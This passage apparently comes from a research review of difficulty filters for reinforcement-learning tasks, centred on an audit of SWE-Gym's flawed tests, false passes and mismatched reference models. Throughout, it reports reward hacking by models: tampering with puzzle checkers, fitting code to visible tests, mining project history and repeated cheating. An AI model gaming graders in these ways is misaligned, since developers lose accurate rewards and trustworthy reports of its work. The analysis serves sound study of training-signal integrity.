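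Luck also partly determines which rarely passed tasks survive a filter, because measurements of low pass rates are noisy. Chakma and colleagues defined hard problems as those with pass rates of at most 10% and tested how well the set could be reproduced. They scored the agreement between two measurements of the same model as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in either. With 8 to 16 attempts per problem, agreement was only 0.63 to 0.73. They projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 attempts.

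A filter that runs during training can sample the same task many times. *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) points out that when a task's recorded pass rate is zero, the next group can only leave it unchanged or raise it. For an exploit with g = 0.05, the chance that a group of eight contains no pass is 66%, but the chance that ten such groups all contain none is less than 2%. If the system keeps returning to the task, it is therefore very likely to enter the training data at some point.

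### Why low pass rates deserve suspicion

False passes are a problem on solvable tasks too, especially when correct attempts are rare. Suppose a grader accepts every correct attempt and 2% of wrong ones. If half of 1,000 attempts are correct, there are 500 correct passes and 10 false ones, so about 2% of the passes are false. If only 2% of the attempts are correct, there are 20 correct passes and about 20 false ones, so about half of the passes are false. The grader's error rates are the same in both cases, but the second task produces nearly twice as many wrong attempts and far fewer correct ones.

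In symbols, if e is the probability that the grader accepts a wrong attempt, then g = (1 − s)e and

share of passes that are false = (1 − s)e / [s + (1 − s)e]

This share grows as s falls and reaches 100% at s = 0, which is the exploit-only case.

A developer doesn't know s and has to infer it from the passes. Rao and colleagues prove that a task's only pass in N attempts is more likely to be false when N is larger. Their calculation assumes that every value of s is equally likely beforehand. With e at 2%, it gives a probability of about 14% that the pass is false when N is 8, and about 56% when N is 64. These probabilities would be higher in a pool full of impossible tasks, where low values of s are more likely from the start.

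Rao and colleagues also checked the prediction on real answers. The model Qwen3-8B attempted mathematics problems up to eight times, and a grader compared its final answers with the reference answers. The problems were grouped by how many attempts it took to get both a pass and a failure. Three people with doctorates in mathematics then reviewed 100 answers from each group that the grader had accepted. They rejected 28% of the answers when it took two attempts, 35% when it took three or four, and 49% when it took five to eight. With 100 answers per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large to be chance. Two language models used as judges rejected far fewer answers, but their rejection rates also roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

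Many of these false passes were correct final answers reached by faulty reasoning, which is different from exploiting a broken task. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) had already reported this pattern. In that paper, 8% of a 62-billion-parameter model's correct final answers came with wrong or incomplete reasoning. The share was 30% on the hardest problems, and also about 30% on problems where the most common answer was wrong and only one of up to 256 samples gave the right one.

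A similar effect occurs in code. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, let models keep trying short programming tasks until a solution passed a limited set of tests, then checked that solution with a more thorough set. The false-positive rate rose with the number of attempts allowed. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later passes came mostly from hard tasks, where a pass was more likely to be false, even though the attempts themselves did not get worse. The rate rose much more steeply for Llama-3.1-70B than for the Code Llama models.

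A low pass rate does not always mean that more of the passing patches are false positives. Zhang and colleagues found that false positives in SWE-Gym made up 19–36% of passing patches at every pass count, and that this share did not fall steadily as tasks got easier.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculations above rely on three assumptions, none quite true: that attempts are independent, that g stays fixed, and, for the shares of false passes, that the grader is equally lenient on every task.

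#### Related attempts

Attempts at the same task can share a faulty server or a leftover file. *PATS* (2026), a paper on training agents with hints, derives the same survival formula but warns that randomness in the environment and differences between tasks violate its assumptions. If a task's chance of passing varies from group to group, applying the formula to its average pass rate overestimates how often the task survives, because the survival curve is concave.

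For example, suppose the exploit in the worked example needs a leftover file that is present for half of the groups, and works 60% of the time when it is. The average g is still 0.3, but the task now survives filtering only 49% of the time instead of 94%. The exploit-only share would be 10.5% after filtering, almost the same as before filtering.

#### A changing false-pass rate

Training can make exploits more common. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a run on 256 code repositories, sorted by how often the model solved them at the start. Without countermeasures, exploitation emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. According to the paper, this happens because when honest solutions are rare, a shortcut is often the only attempt in the group that earns a reward.

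If g is 0.01 when the developer screens the pool, a one-off filter with eight attempts will remove the task 92% of the time, and a removed task stays out. A filter that runs during training retests the task, so if the model learns similar exploits on other tasks and g rises, the task will pass more often and add to the gradient. The filter will usually reject the task again once g is close to 1, but by then the model exploits it almost every time.

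#### Unequal graders

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that a constant e is unrealistic, since a random guess is more likely to pass a multiple-choice question than an open-ended one. Harder tasks may well have a higher e. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which models false positives and false negatives as separate rates, predicts that tests for code will become less thorough and less reliable as problems get harder. Models may also search more for exploits when tasks are hard. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle and two puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat built into each game. For most models and games, the cheating rate rose with difficulty, as Thaman found for multi-step office and data work. If e rose to 10% on a task where 2% of attempts are correct, 83% of the passes would be false instead of about half.

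Grader errors may also be concentrated in a few tasks. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models produced more false positives than stronger ones, and that tasks with poor tests accounted for most of this difference. Concentration changes which pass rates are suspicious. Suppose 2% of attempts are correct on each of a set of hard tasks, and nine tenths of the tasks have perfect graders while the rest have graders that accept 20% of wrong attempts. The average e is still 2%, and about half of all passes are still false. But the tasks with perfect graders have a pass rate of 2% and no false passes, while those with poor graders have a pass rate of about 22%, and 91% of their passes are false.

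In this case, only the low pass rates are trustworthy, and the faulty tasks look moderately difficult. A filter with eight attempts would keep 86% of the faulty tasks but only 15% of the sound ones, raising the share of faulty tasks from 10% to 39%.

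## What an audit of SWE-Gym found in the tasks that survive a filter

The examples above used invented pools of tasks. Seeing what a filter does to a real pool requires judging each task's grader without looking at the task's pass rate, and Zhang and colleagues did this for SWE-Gym. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the collection in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* as an environment for training coding agents. Builders of such collections usually check only that the hidden tests fail on the old code and pass on the project's own fix, known as the reference fix. A task can pass this check and still produce false negatives and false positives.

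### How the audit worked

After removing duplicates and tasks that didn't run properly, Zhang and colleagues had 2,265 tasks to audit, which they did with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. For each task, both models read the issue, the reference fix, the relevant code and the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. They judged whether each assertion (a single check within a test) might reject a correct patch. Neither model saw pass rates, so a low pass rate could not bias it towards finding a fault.

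When either model flagged an assertion, the models wrote a patch called a witness, which follows the issue but differs from the reference fix in the flagged detail. They then ran the tests on it. A flag became a verdict only if the witness failed the assertion and the model that wrote it judged it a reasonable reading of the issue. In one task from DVC, a data management tool, the test relied on a private method and a private flag that the issue never named. On 374 tasks, mostly ones where the models disagreed or were unsure, they reviewed each other's witnesses and debated. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

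Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that rejected a reasonable fix. In about half of these, the tests checked behaviour that wasn't requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices were each a factor in about a fifth.

Running a witness proves that the test rejects it, but someone still has to decide whether the witness is a fair reading of the issue. In a task from MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the issue reported that a conversion function added a dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. It traced the fault to a NumPy function and gave the number 2 as an example. The hidden test also tried a plain integer. One model judged that the issue covered only arrays, while the other judged that a fix that left integers wrong hadn't dealt with the cause. Both models upheld 963 verdicts, and only one model upheld the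 other 128, including this one.

Two of the researchers also labelled 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts, judging whether the issue or the code settled what each assertion checked. Both answered no for all 8 assertions from tasks that the base model never passed, but for only 25 of the 37 from tasks it sometimes passed. About a third of the flags in the second group, whose tasks survive a filter, are therefore open to dispute. The audit seems to have missed few errors, since a closer look at 79 randomly chosen tasks that it had cleared led to only two verdicts.

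Zhang and colleagues repaired tasks by adding the missing requirement to the prompt, and almost always left the tests alone, as in the moto example. They accepted 184 of 588 attempted repairs, after checking that the added text didn't give away the solution and auditing the repaired task again. On the 154 repaired tasks they measured before and after, the base model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts after the repair. On 92 unchanged tasks they measured again, the average stayed the same. This is good evidence that many of the audit's verdicts are right, although it covers only repairs that had already passed several checks. The 1,087 tasks that remained after repairs and removals make up SWE-Gym-Verified. The audit cost at least $1.30 per task in language-model use.

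### Where the overly strict tests are

To compare tasks of different difficulty, Zhang and colleagues used Orig, a set of 512 tasks with their original prompts and tests. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B, attempted each task eight times. It never passed 77 of them and passed the other 435 between one and seven times. A task counted as flawed if its tests rejected correct fixes and the audit removed it instead of repairing it. Of the 77 tasks the model never passed, 57 (74%) were flawed, compared with 85 (20%) of the other 435.

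The contrast doesn't depend much on the definition. The shares are 68% and 13% when counting only verdicts that both models upheld. In the larger pool from which Orig came, they are 61% and 21% based on labels by human annotators from a separate project, PAIChecker. Among tasks with only one test that had to go from failing to passing, the shares were still 62% and 12%. This makes the number of tests an unlikely explanation for the pattern, even though a task with more tests is harder to pass and has more places for an unfair assertion.

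The model failed some of the never-passed tasks in all eight attempts only by chance. Zhang and colleagues gave it 16 more attempts and a bigger budget on the never-passed tasks in the larger pool. Of the tasks it still never passed, 79% were flawed, compared with 34% of those it now passed at least once. That 34% is still higher than the 18% for the pool's sometimes-passed tasks, so a developer who makes more attempts to recover hard tasks also brings back many flawed ones.

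*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, reports a similar pattern. The team built an agent that explores a task's code and judges whether the prompt is clear and whether the tests match it. On tasks from SWE-rebench, another collection made from GitHub, low-quality tasks were much more common among those that an internal Qwen model never solved. The agent rates the task as a whole, so it doesn't identify which assertion is at fault. It was also less accurate at judging whether the tests matched the prompt than whether the prompt was clear. The version that was best at judging the match scored 81 on it and 91 on clarity, using F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

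OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 often-failed tasks. The model o3 had attempted each task 64 times, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. Of these tasks, 59.4% had serious flaws: 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked functionality the prompt didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. In one task of the first kind, from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the prompt never gives. In one of the second kind, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change fixed three separate issues, but the prompt describes only one.

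OpenAI did not audit easier tasks for comparison, but *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* covers the whole benchmark. Its two model judges flagged 85% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. To check the flags, the researchers had a model loosen the tests on flagged tasks, then regraded the patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed. Loosening any test will let some bad patches through, and when the researchers forced the model to loosen tests on unflagged tasks, 29% passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks suggests that many of the patches rejected there were correct.

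All four audits used software tasks from GitHub, where different people write the prompt and the tests at different times. When a task in such a collection has a pass rate of zero, unfair tests are at least as likely to be the reason as difficulty.

### What the filter removes and what it keeps

Zhang and colleagues also built Orig+Filter, a version of Orig that replaces the 77 never-passed tasks with 77 sometimes-passed tasks from the same pool. They trained the base model on each set three times, with a different random seed each time. The table shows their figures and simple arithmetic based on them.

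| | Orig | Orig+Filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never-passed tasks | 77 | 0 |
| Flawed tasks | 142 of 512 (28%) | 97 of 512 (19%) |
| Groups in which every attempt failed | 20.7% | 8.3% |
| Groups that carry gradient | 61.6% | 70.8% |
| Share of gradient-carrying groups from flawed tasks | 20.4% | 19.9% |

In Orig, dropping the never-passed tasks lowers the share of flawed tasks from 28% to 19%, because it keeps 60% of the flawed tasks and 95% of the rest. Flawed tasks survive less often because tests that reject correct work push pass rates towards zero. In the worked example, the filter raised the share of exploit-only tasks because they survived more often than the other tasks.

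This benefit is even larger in the pool than in Orig, where the researchers limited never-passed tasks to 15% of the set. Such tasks made up 54% of the pool, and removing them would have cut the share of flawed tasks from about 47% to 18%. However, the pool already excluded tasks that the model always passed, so the comparison tests only a filter's lower limit on pass count. Adding an upper limit would raise the flawed share again, because tasks with higher pass counts are less often flawed and the limit would remove mostly sound ones.

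The last row of the table matters more for training, and it hardly changes. The three runs on Orig produced 3,840 groups of eight attempts, of which 2,365 carried gradient. The 57 flawed tasks that the model had never passed accounted for 11% of all groups but only 0.9% of those that carried gradient. The 85 flawed tasks that it sometimes passed accounted for 19.5% of the groups that carried gradient. Removing the 57 never-passed tasks saves compute but eliminates only 4% of the gradient-carrying groups that come from flawed tasks.

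As in the worked example, more groups produce a gradient after filtering, so for the same number of training steps, the number from flawed tasks rises from 482 to about 540.

#### What the flawed groups reward

One of the never-passed tasks, from moto, is to add pagination (splitting a long list of results into pages) to one function. A hidden test also requires it in a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Across five groups, 30 of the 40 attempts failed only the second function's test. Only one attempt changed that function, and it was the only one to earn a reward. Four groups therefore produced no gradient, and the fifth rewarded doing more than the issue required.

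A filter keeps the pandas task about the JSON warning. The task came up in six groups in the two Orig runs for which Zhang and colleagues had results for individual tests. Eight attempts passed, and 15 failed only the test that checks for the required wording. When the researchers removed that check, 11 of the 15 passed.

Some attempts on a flawed task fail for good reasons, so a flawed test doesn't spoil every group. To find out how often the unfair assertions caused the failures, Zhang and colleagues switched them off and reran the tests on attempts that had earned no reward. They could do this cleanly for 20 of the flawed tasks that the model sometimes passed. Of the rerun attempts, 30% now passed, and 26 of the 49 gradient-carrying groups contained at least one of these new passes. If the same proportion held for all 85 tasks, about a tenth of Orig's gradient-carrying groups would include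 a patch that failed only because of an unfair assertion.

That estimate depends on accepting the audit's verdicts and on 20 tasks whose assertions happened to be easy to remove. If only verdicts upheld by both models are counted, flawed tasks that are sometimes passed make up 12.2% of the gradient-carrying groups instead of 19.5%. The harmful part of the signal is therefore probably closer to a tenth than a fifth.

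### Four training sets compared

Zhang and colleagues built two more sets to find out whether flawed tasks make training worse. Clean contains 512 tasks from SWE-Gym-Verified with nearly the same spread of difficulty as Orig, including 77 that the base model never passed. Clean and Orig share 314 tasks. Only 42 of Clean's tasks have repaired prompts, so the comparison is mainly between flawed tasks and the audited tasks that replaced them. Clean+FP has the same tasks as Clean, with extra tests intended to catch wrong patches.

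Each run lasted 80 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, so the model went through its training set two and a half times. The researchers used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to choose the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from each run. They then tested it on the rest of that benchmark and on the revised SWE-bench Pro. The scores are the percentage of attempts that passed, averaged over three runs for each training set.

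| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Average gain over base model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 57.2 | 53.8 | |
| Orig | 60.2 | 53.5 | +1.4 |
| Orig+Filter | 61.3 | 51.4 | +0.9 |
| Clean | 62.6 | 56.2 | +3.9 |
| Clean+FP | 62.6 | 57.3 | +4.5 |

Clean beat Orig by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro. On each benchmark alone, some Orig runs did better than some Clean runs, but on the average of the two, each of the three Clean runs gained more than every one of the three Orig runs. If the sets were equally good, that would happen by chance one time in 20. This is fairly good evidence that auditing helps, for an experiment of this size, but how much it helps is uncertain.

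The results for the filter are noisier. One Orig+Filter run scored 5.7 points below the base model on SWE-bench Pro. Without that run, the average gain would be 2.3 points and the filter would look slightly helpful, so it is unclear whether filtering helped or hurt. Clean's lead over Orig+Filter is more robust, averaging 3.1 points and staying at 1.6 or more no matter which single run is left out.

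Orig+Filter had the highest share of gradient-carrying groups, 70.8% against 65.9% for Clean, and the highest rewards during training, but Clean came first. The number of gradient-carrying groups therefore didn't by itself determine how much a model learned. Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for Clean's lead, and their runs can't separate them. One is that Clean had removed the tasks whose unfair tests supplied a fifth of Orig's gradient-carrying groups. The other is that Clean's never-passed tasks were mostly just hard, so the model began to pass some of them during training. Those tasks supplied 6.9% of Clean's gradient-carrying groups, compared with 2.6% for the never-passed tasks in Orig. If the second explanation is right, a filter's lower limit also does some harm, because it discards hard tasks worth keeping.

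On the 100 tasks used to choose checkpoints, models trained on the different sets scored about the same until step 40, then diverged. The Orig models peaked at 52.5% at step 30 and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the Clean models ended at 53.0% and the Orig+Filter models at 49.3%. The final comparison therefore used Orig checkpoints from near their peak, and a developer who trained for all 80 steps without selecting checkpoints this way might have seen a larger difference.

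*The Verification Horizon* also reports a gain from auditing. Removing tasks the agent judged to be poor raised an internal Qwen model's scores on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, and barely changed its score on SWE-bench Verified. But the model had never passed many of the poor tasks, so the gain may have come from more gradient per step as well as from more accurate rewards. Matching Clean and Orig for difficulty removes most of that ambiguity.

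### Extra tests made no detectable difference

Clean+FP was an attempt to deal with false positives. Zhang and colleagues counted a passing patch as a false positive only if both models labelled it incorrect and a counterexample confirmed this. A counterexample is a script whose output is the same on the old code and the reference fix but different on the patch, which shows that the patch broke something. By this standard, 26% of the 1,854 distinct passing patches on Clean's tasks were false positives, and 224 of the 432 tasks with a passing patch had at least one false positive.

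The researchers turned counterexamples into new tests and discarded any test that rejected a patch not known to be wrong. This left 493 tests on 143 of the 512 tasks. In a sample of patches that had passed during training, the new tests caught 25% of the false positives. About half of the false positives were on tasks that had no new tests.

On the 143 tasks, the average reward during training was about 13 points lower with the new tests than without them. The model may have found the stricter tests harder, or the tests may have rejected patches that would have passed before. To distinguish these explanations, Zhang and colleagues applied the new tests to patches from two of the Clean runs, which had trained without them. The reward fell by 13.2 and 14.5 points. The models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points more often than the models trained without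 them, so training had hardly adapted the models to the tests.

Scores on the two benchmarks didn't change detectably either. Clean+FP scored 0.1 points lower than Clean on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, where its three runs ranged from 54.9% to 61.6%. The benchmarks use their original tests, which also accept some wrong patches. A model that had learned to write fewer such patches might not score any higher, so this result is weak evidence that false positives are harmless.

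In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did see higher scores on SWE-bench Verified after strengthening tests, though mostly in single runs. They strengthened the tests for all 4,889 tasks in their set, where each task's original tests had accepted a plausible wrong patch. In Clean+FP, only 28% of tasks had new tests. The two results are compatible if that was too few for the effect to be visible.

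### Why false positives appear at every pass rate

If a grader accepted a fixed share e of wrong attempts, false positives would be concentrated on tasks with low pass rates. Substituting s = p − g into the earlier formula g = (1 − s)e gives

share of passes that are false = [e / (1 − e)] × (1 − p) / p

For any value of e, this share is predicted to be 49 times as high at one pass in eight attempts as at seven. In SWE-Gym, it ranged only from 19% to 36% and did not fall steadily as the number of passes rose. Eight attempts give a noisy estimate of a pass rate, which would reduce the predicted ratio, but noise is unlikely to reduce it from 49 to the observed ratio of less than 2.

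The tests therefore can't accept wrong attempts at the same rate on every task. For about 26% of passes to be false at both ends of the range, the tests would have to accept roughly 4% of wrong attempts on tasks with a pass rate of one in eight and 65% on tasks with a pass rate of seven in eight. These figures are rough because they treat each distinct patch as one attempt. The tests might accept a much larger share of wrong attempts on tasks that look easy for several reasons.

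Lenient tests are one cause of a high pass rate, as in the earlier example where grader errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Attempts at the same task may also repeat the same mistake. On a task from pydantic, a library for checking data, five of the seven distinct passing patches were false positives. On the pandas task where a patch ignored the `into` argument, five of six were. The constant-error model assumes that each wrong attempt has a small, independent chance of being accepted, but on these tasks several attempts seem to have made the same mistake, which the tests didn't catch.

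Wrong patches on easy tasks may also be closer to correct. A patch that fixes the reported problem but breaks a neighbouring case can pass tests written for the reported problem, while a failed attempt at a hard task is more likely to fail its tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026), which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, includes a manual review of 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. Of these, 47% had wrong logic and 35% handled the main case but overlooked others.

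The flat pattern could also partly result from how Zhang and colleagues counted. Their rule finds patches that break existing behaviour but misses patches that fix only part of the problem, which may be more common on hard tasks. Another 37% of passing patches were undetermined, because the models hadn't both labelled them correct and no counterexample was confirmed. If many of these were wrong and concentrated at low pass rates, the true share of false passes could still fall as tasks got easier. The count may also include some correct patches. When the two researchers checked 15 of the false positives, one judged only 10 to be incorrect and the other 12.

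Reading tests seems to catch this kind of error less often than running patches against them. In its later audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI had human reviewers choose the main problem with each broken task. They chose low test coverage for 9.4% of the benchmark, while an automated pipeline flagged it as the main problem for 4.1%. Liu and colleagues had a model write wrong patches and run them through the tests. For 30% of the 17,861 tasks, at least one wrong patch passed. The two studies covered different tasks, so the difference in method explains at most part of the gap.

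Raising the lower limit on pass rates would therefore do little about false positives in a collection like SWE-Gym. It would remove more of the tasks whose tests are too strict, which make up a smaller share of tasks as pass rates rise, but it would also remove the hardest sound tasks.

### Memory, mistakes and gaming

Most of the errors in the SWE-Gym audit that contribute gradient are not exploits. Passes on the flawed tasks that survive a filter are often lucky matches, like the two pandas patches, so these tasks are not exploit-only. The false positives are patches that break something, and the audit judged them by their effect on the code, not by whether the model was trying to deceive the grader. The model also had little to exploit, because the tests were hidden and the researchers had cut off each project's history before the fix, so the model couldn't look it up there.

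A model sometimes produces a detail it was never given by making the same conventional choice as the project's developers. It may also have memorized the project. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that the audit had identified as almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the parameter appeared around version 4.1. Memorization may also explain the two pandas patches that matched the developers' warning word for word, since a sentence of that length is unlikely to match by chance.

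A filter can't distinguish a model that remembers a project from one that can work out the solution. The SWE-Gym results confirm that a filter keeps faulty tasks when their faults produce intermediate pass rates, and that these faults reach the training signal. The same argument applies in theory to exploit-only tasks, but the audit doesn't include a count of them.

Other training set-ups give a model more to exploit. For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team had an automated reviewer examine a model's attempts at software tasks during development. The team had already removed later commits from the project histories and blocked network access where a task didn't need it. Even so, the reviewer found that 30% of attempts fitted the code to visible tests, 21% searched the project's history and 4% retrieved an existing solution. Attempts that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time and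 those that fitted the code to visible tests passed 52% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. The model may have fitted code to visible tests mainly on tasks that it would otherwise have failed, so the below-average pass rate doesn't mean that this shortcut was useless.

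## What a filter inherits from its reference model

In the SWE-Gym audit, the pass counts came from the same 9-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues then trained. Other developers measure pass rates with one model and train another. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) selected 500 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model solved 30–50% of the time, then used them to train six models, including one with 14 billion parameters. A problem that the small model solves 40% of the time may be trivial for one nine times its size. The filter's results also depend on which grader exploits the reference model finds and which of those it uses.

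### What a pass rate depends on

A task's pass rate depends on the model attempting it and on that model's tools, prompt and budget. In *ImpossibleBench* and *CheatBench*, changing the prompt or the tools alone greatly changed some models' cheating rates.

The step budget can matter as much. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 100 software tasks written by practising engineers, with a limit of 1,000 steps per run (a step is one turn by the model). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%, but Opus 5.5 took a median of 160 steps and Astra took 33. At least three quarters of the Opus 5.5 runs lasted 128 steps or more, while three quarters of Astra's lasted 44 or fewer. If the models had worked in the same way, a limit of 100 steps would have cut off most of the Opus 5.5 runs but left most of Astra's unaffected.

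A low limit on answer length doesn't always distort which problems are classed as hard. When Chakma and colleagues raised the limit on their mathematics problems from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens, the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two measurements at the same limit.

Even the sampling method affects the result. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a number puzzle in which a model can tamper with the checker or the puzzle itself. After training, one model tampered in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose the most probable next token, and in 85.0% when it sampled with the usual randomness. Always choosing the most probable token also makes repeated attempts nearly identical, so a filter would measure pass rates close to 0 or 1 for almost every task.

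### How well pass rates transfer between models

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* compares current models directly, with five attempts per model on each task. The grader awards partial credit, so the results are scores, not pass rates. Opus 5.5 and Astra did about equally well overall, but their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. Their scores differed by at least 40 points on 14 of the 100 tasks, with Opus 5.5 ahead on eight and Astra on six.

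Random variation between runs explains little of the low correlation. Based on the spreads that Vrdoljak and colleagues report, correcting for it would raise the correlation to only about 0.45. Differences in tools may explain more, since each model used tools in its own developer's style. The researchers also selected tasks that were hard for frontier models, which removes tasks that both models do well on and tends to lower the correlation. Two strong models would probably agree more in an unselected pool, but a difficulty filter also selects hard tasks, so the low figure may be a fair guide to how much models agree on the tasks it keeps.

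Noise is a bigger problem when the models are more alike. Chakma and colleagues trained the same small model five times with different random seeds and listed the hard problems for each model, using 32 attempts per problem. The overlap score described earlier was 0.751 for lists from different models and 0.798 for two lists from the same model, so about four fifths of the disagreement between models was sampling noise. Without repeat measurements of each model's pass rates, noise will look like a difference between the models.

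Human measures of difficulty are not a good substitute. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) tested open models on LeetCode programming problems and found correlations of only 0.13 to 0.36 between their results and the share of human submissions that the site accepts. A model that did worse than another overall could still do better on some combinations of problem and programming language.

A mismatch can also affect training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025), Qwen3-4B improved steadily on a set of 30,000 problems, while the older Qwen2.5-7B soon stopped improving on the same set with the same algorithm. The researchers then measured the older model's pass rates, with eight attempts per problem, and built a set with the same spread of difficulty for that model as the original had for Qwen3-4B.

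Such differences don't always matter. Chakma and colleagues tried two ways of choosing which hard problems to remove. One discarded 5.0% of the usable training signal and the other 27.6%. The trained models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real difference of that size.

None of these studies separates honest passes from false ones. They show that models disagree about which tasks are hard, but not whether it is common or rare for a model to pass an exploit-only task at an intermediate rate.

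### Four mismatches and their effects

The table lists four ways in which the reference model can mislead a filter about the trainee, the model being trained.

| Reference model | Wrongly kept | Wrongly dropped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploits a task that the trainee would not | Exploit-only tasks that give the trainee almost no gradient | Solvable tasks that the reference passes every time with an exploit |
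| Declines an exploit that the trainee later finds | Solvable tasks with exploitable graders | None for this reason |
| Fails a sound task that another model solves | None for this reason | Sound tasks, treated as impossible |
| Shares the trainee's errors | Tasks whose graders reward the shared error | Sound tasks that both models fail |

#### The reference exploits a task that the trainee would not

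Suppose the reference model passes an exploit-only task 30% of the time and the trainee would pass it 1% of the time. With eight attempts, the filter keeps the task 94% of the time, but only 8% of the trainee's groups produce a gradient. At first, most of the compute spent on the task is wasted. The task also stays in the training set, where the trainee may later learn to exploit it.

The same mismatch can have the opposite effect on a solvable task. If the reference model finds a shortcut and passes every time, the filter discards the task as too easy, even if the trainee would have solved it half the time without the shortcut. Discarding the task is less of a loss than that success rate suggests, because the grader is exploitable and the trainee might have found the shortcut too.

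Models differ in how they reach a pass. *AgentLens* (2026) scored the quality of the work behind passing attempts by eight models and labelled some passes lucky. The label describes how a model worked, so a lucky pass isn't necessarily a wrong patch. On the 22 software tasks that all eight models had solved at least once, 0% of Claude Opus 4.5's passes were labelled lucky, compared with 17.5% for its successor, Opus 4.6, and 21.4% for GPT-4.1. The gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that two models from the same developer aren't necessarily interchangeable.

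#### The reference declines an exploit that the trainee later finds

A reference model that never exploits graders has a pass rate of zero on tasks that can be passed only through an exploit, so the filter's lower limit removes them all. This is a good reason to choose such a model. But it doesn't help the filter remove solvable tasks with exploitable graders. If the model solves one of these tasks honestly 40% of the time, the filter keeps the task, and the developer can't tell from the honest passes that the grader would also accept a shortcut.

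The trainee may find the shortcut later. Liu and colleagues warn that loose tests create more opportunities for reward hacking as training leads a model to try a wider range of patches. In *Countdown-Code*, reinforcement learning alone taught Qwen2.5-3B to exploit the puzzle, but not the larger Qwen2.5-7B. After the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on examples that included exploits, reinforcement learning took its exploit rate to about 96%. Pass rates measured before the fine-tuning would have done little to predict this, even though the reference and the trainee would have been the same model.

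Ordinary changes in the model during training add to the problem. *DARE* (2026) compared difficulty estimates from several methods with the model's current failure rate during training. The errors of all the existing methods started to grow after about 40 steps.

A model's exploit rate can also depend on what it remembers from earlier attempts. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* reports that when models could keep notes from one game to the next, a model that had cheated once tended to cheat again. A reference model that starts every attempt afresh would not show this pattern, so its exploit rate may not match that of a trainee that keeps notes.

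#### The reference fails a sound task that another model solves

One *ExpertCrowd-SWE* task requires changing how cancelling a job interacts with its result in Asynq, a library for running background jobs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on all five runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.6% on it, though its average across the benchmark was less than half that of Opus 5.5. A developer who used Opus 5.5 as the reference and treated a zero as a sign that a task was impossible would have discarded this one.

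Opus 5.5 may have made progress on the task despite its zeros. Some of the benchmark's tasks give a score of zero if a patch violates certain conditions, such as leaving the project's own tests unchanged, and Vrdoljak and colleagues cite this task as the clearest example of the effect of such conditions. The model might have scored much better with a grader that checked only the new behaviour. The pass rate therefore depends on how well the model's habits fit the grader's rules, as well as on whether it can write the code.

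The engineers who wrote these tasks ran each finished task five times with Claude Opus 5. If every run scored zero, they had to check the task, because a broken grader would also give all zeros. They did not have to discard it, since their own solution scored 100%.

#### The reference shares the trainee's errors

Suppose a mathematics problem has a wrong reference answer. If the reference model and the trainee both tend to make the mistake that produces this answer, the reference model's false passes keep the problem in the training set, and the trainee is then rewarded for the mistake. If the two models have different weaknesses, the reference model is more likely to fail every attempt, and the filter removes the problem.

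In the extreme case, the trainee serves as its own reference. Its pass rates are then the best forecast of which tasks will produce gradient but the worst check on whether those tasks are sound, because any mistake that could earn a false reward in training can also earn one during screening. Developers who use one set of pass rates both to choose useful difficulty and to remove bad tasks therefore face a tradeoff, since a reference close to the trainee is better for choosing difficulty and one that differs from it is better for removing bad tasks.

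How far models share errors seems to depend on the type of task. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes rules for recognising one model's typical mistakes and reports tests of them on other models. For summaries that were supposed to leave out names, the rules transferred well, because leaking a name was by far the most common error for every model. For molecules and MLIR, a language used inside compilers, they hardly transferred.

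### The attacker determines how many tasks look exploitable

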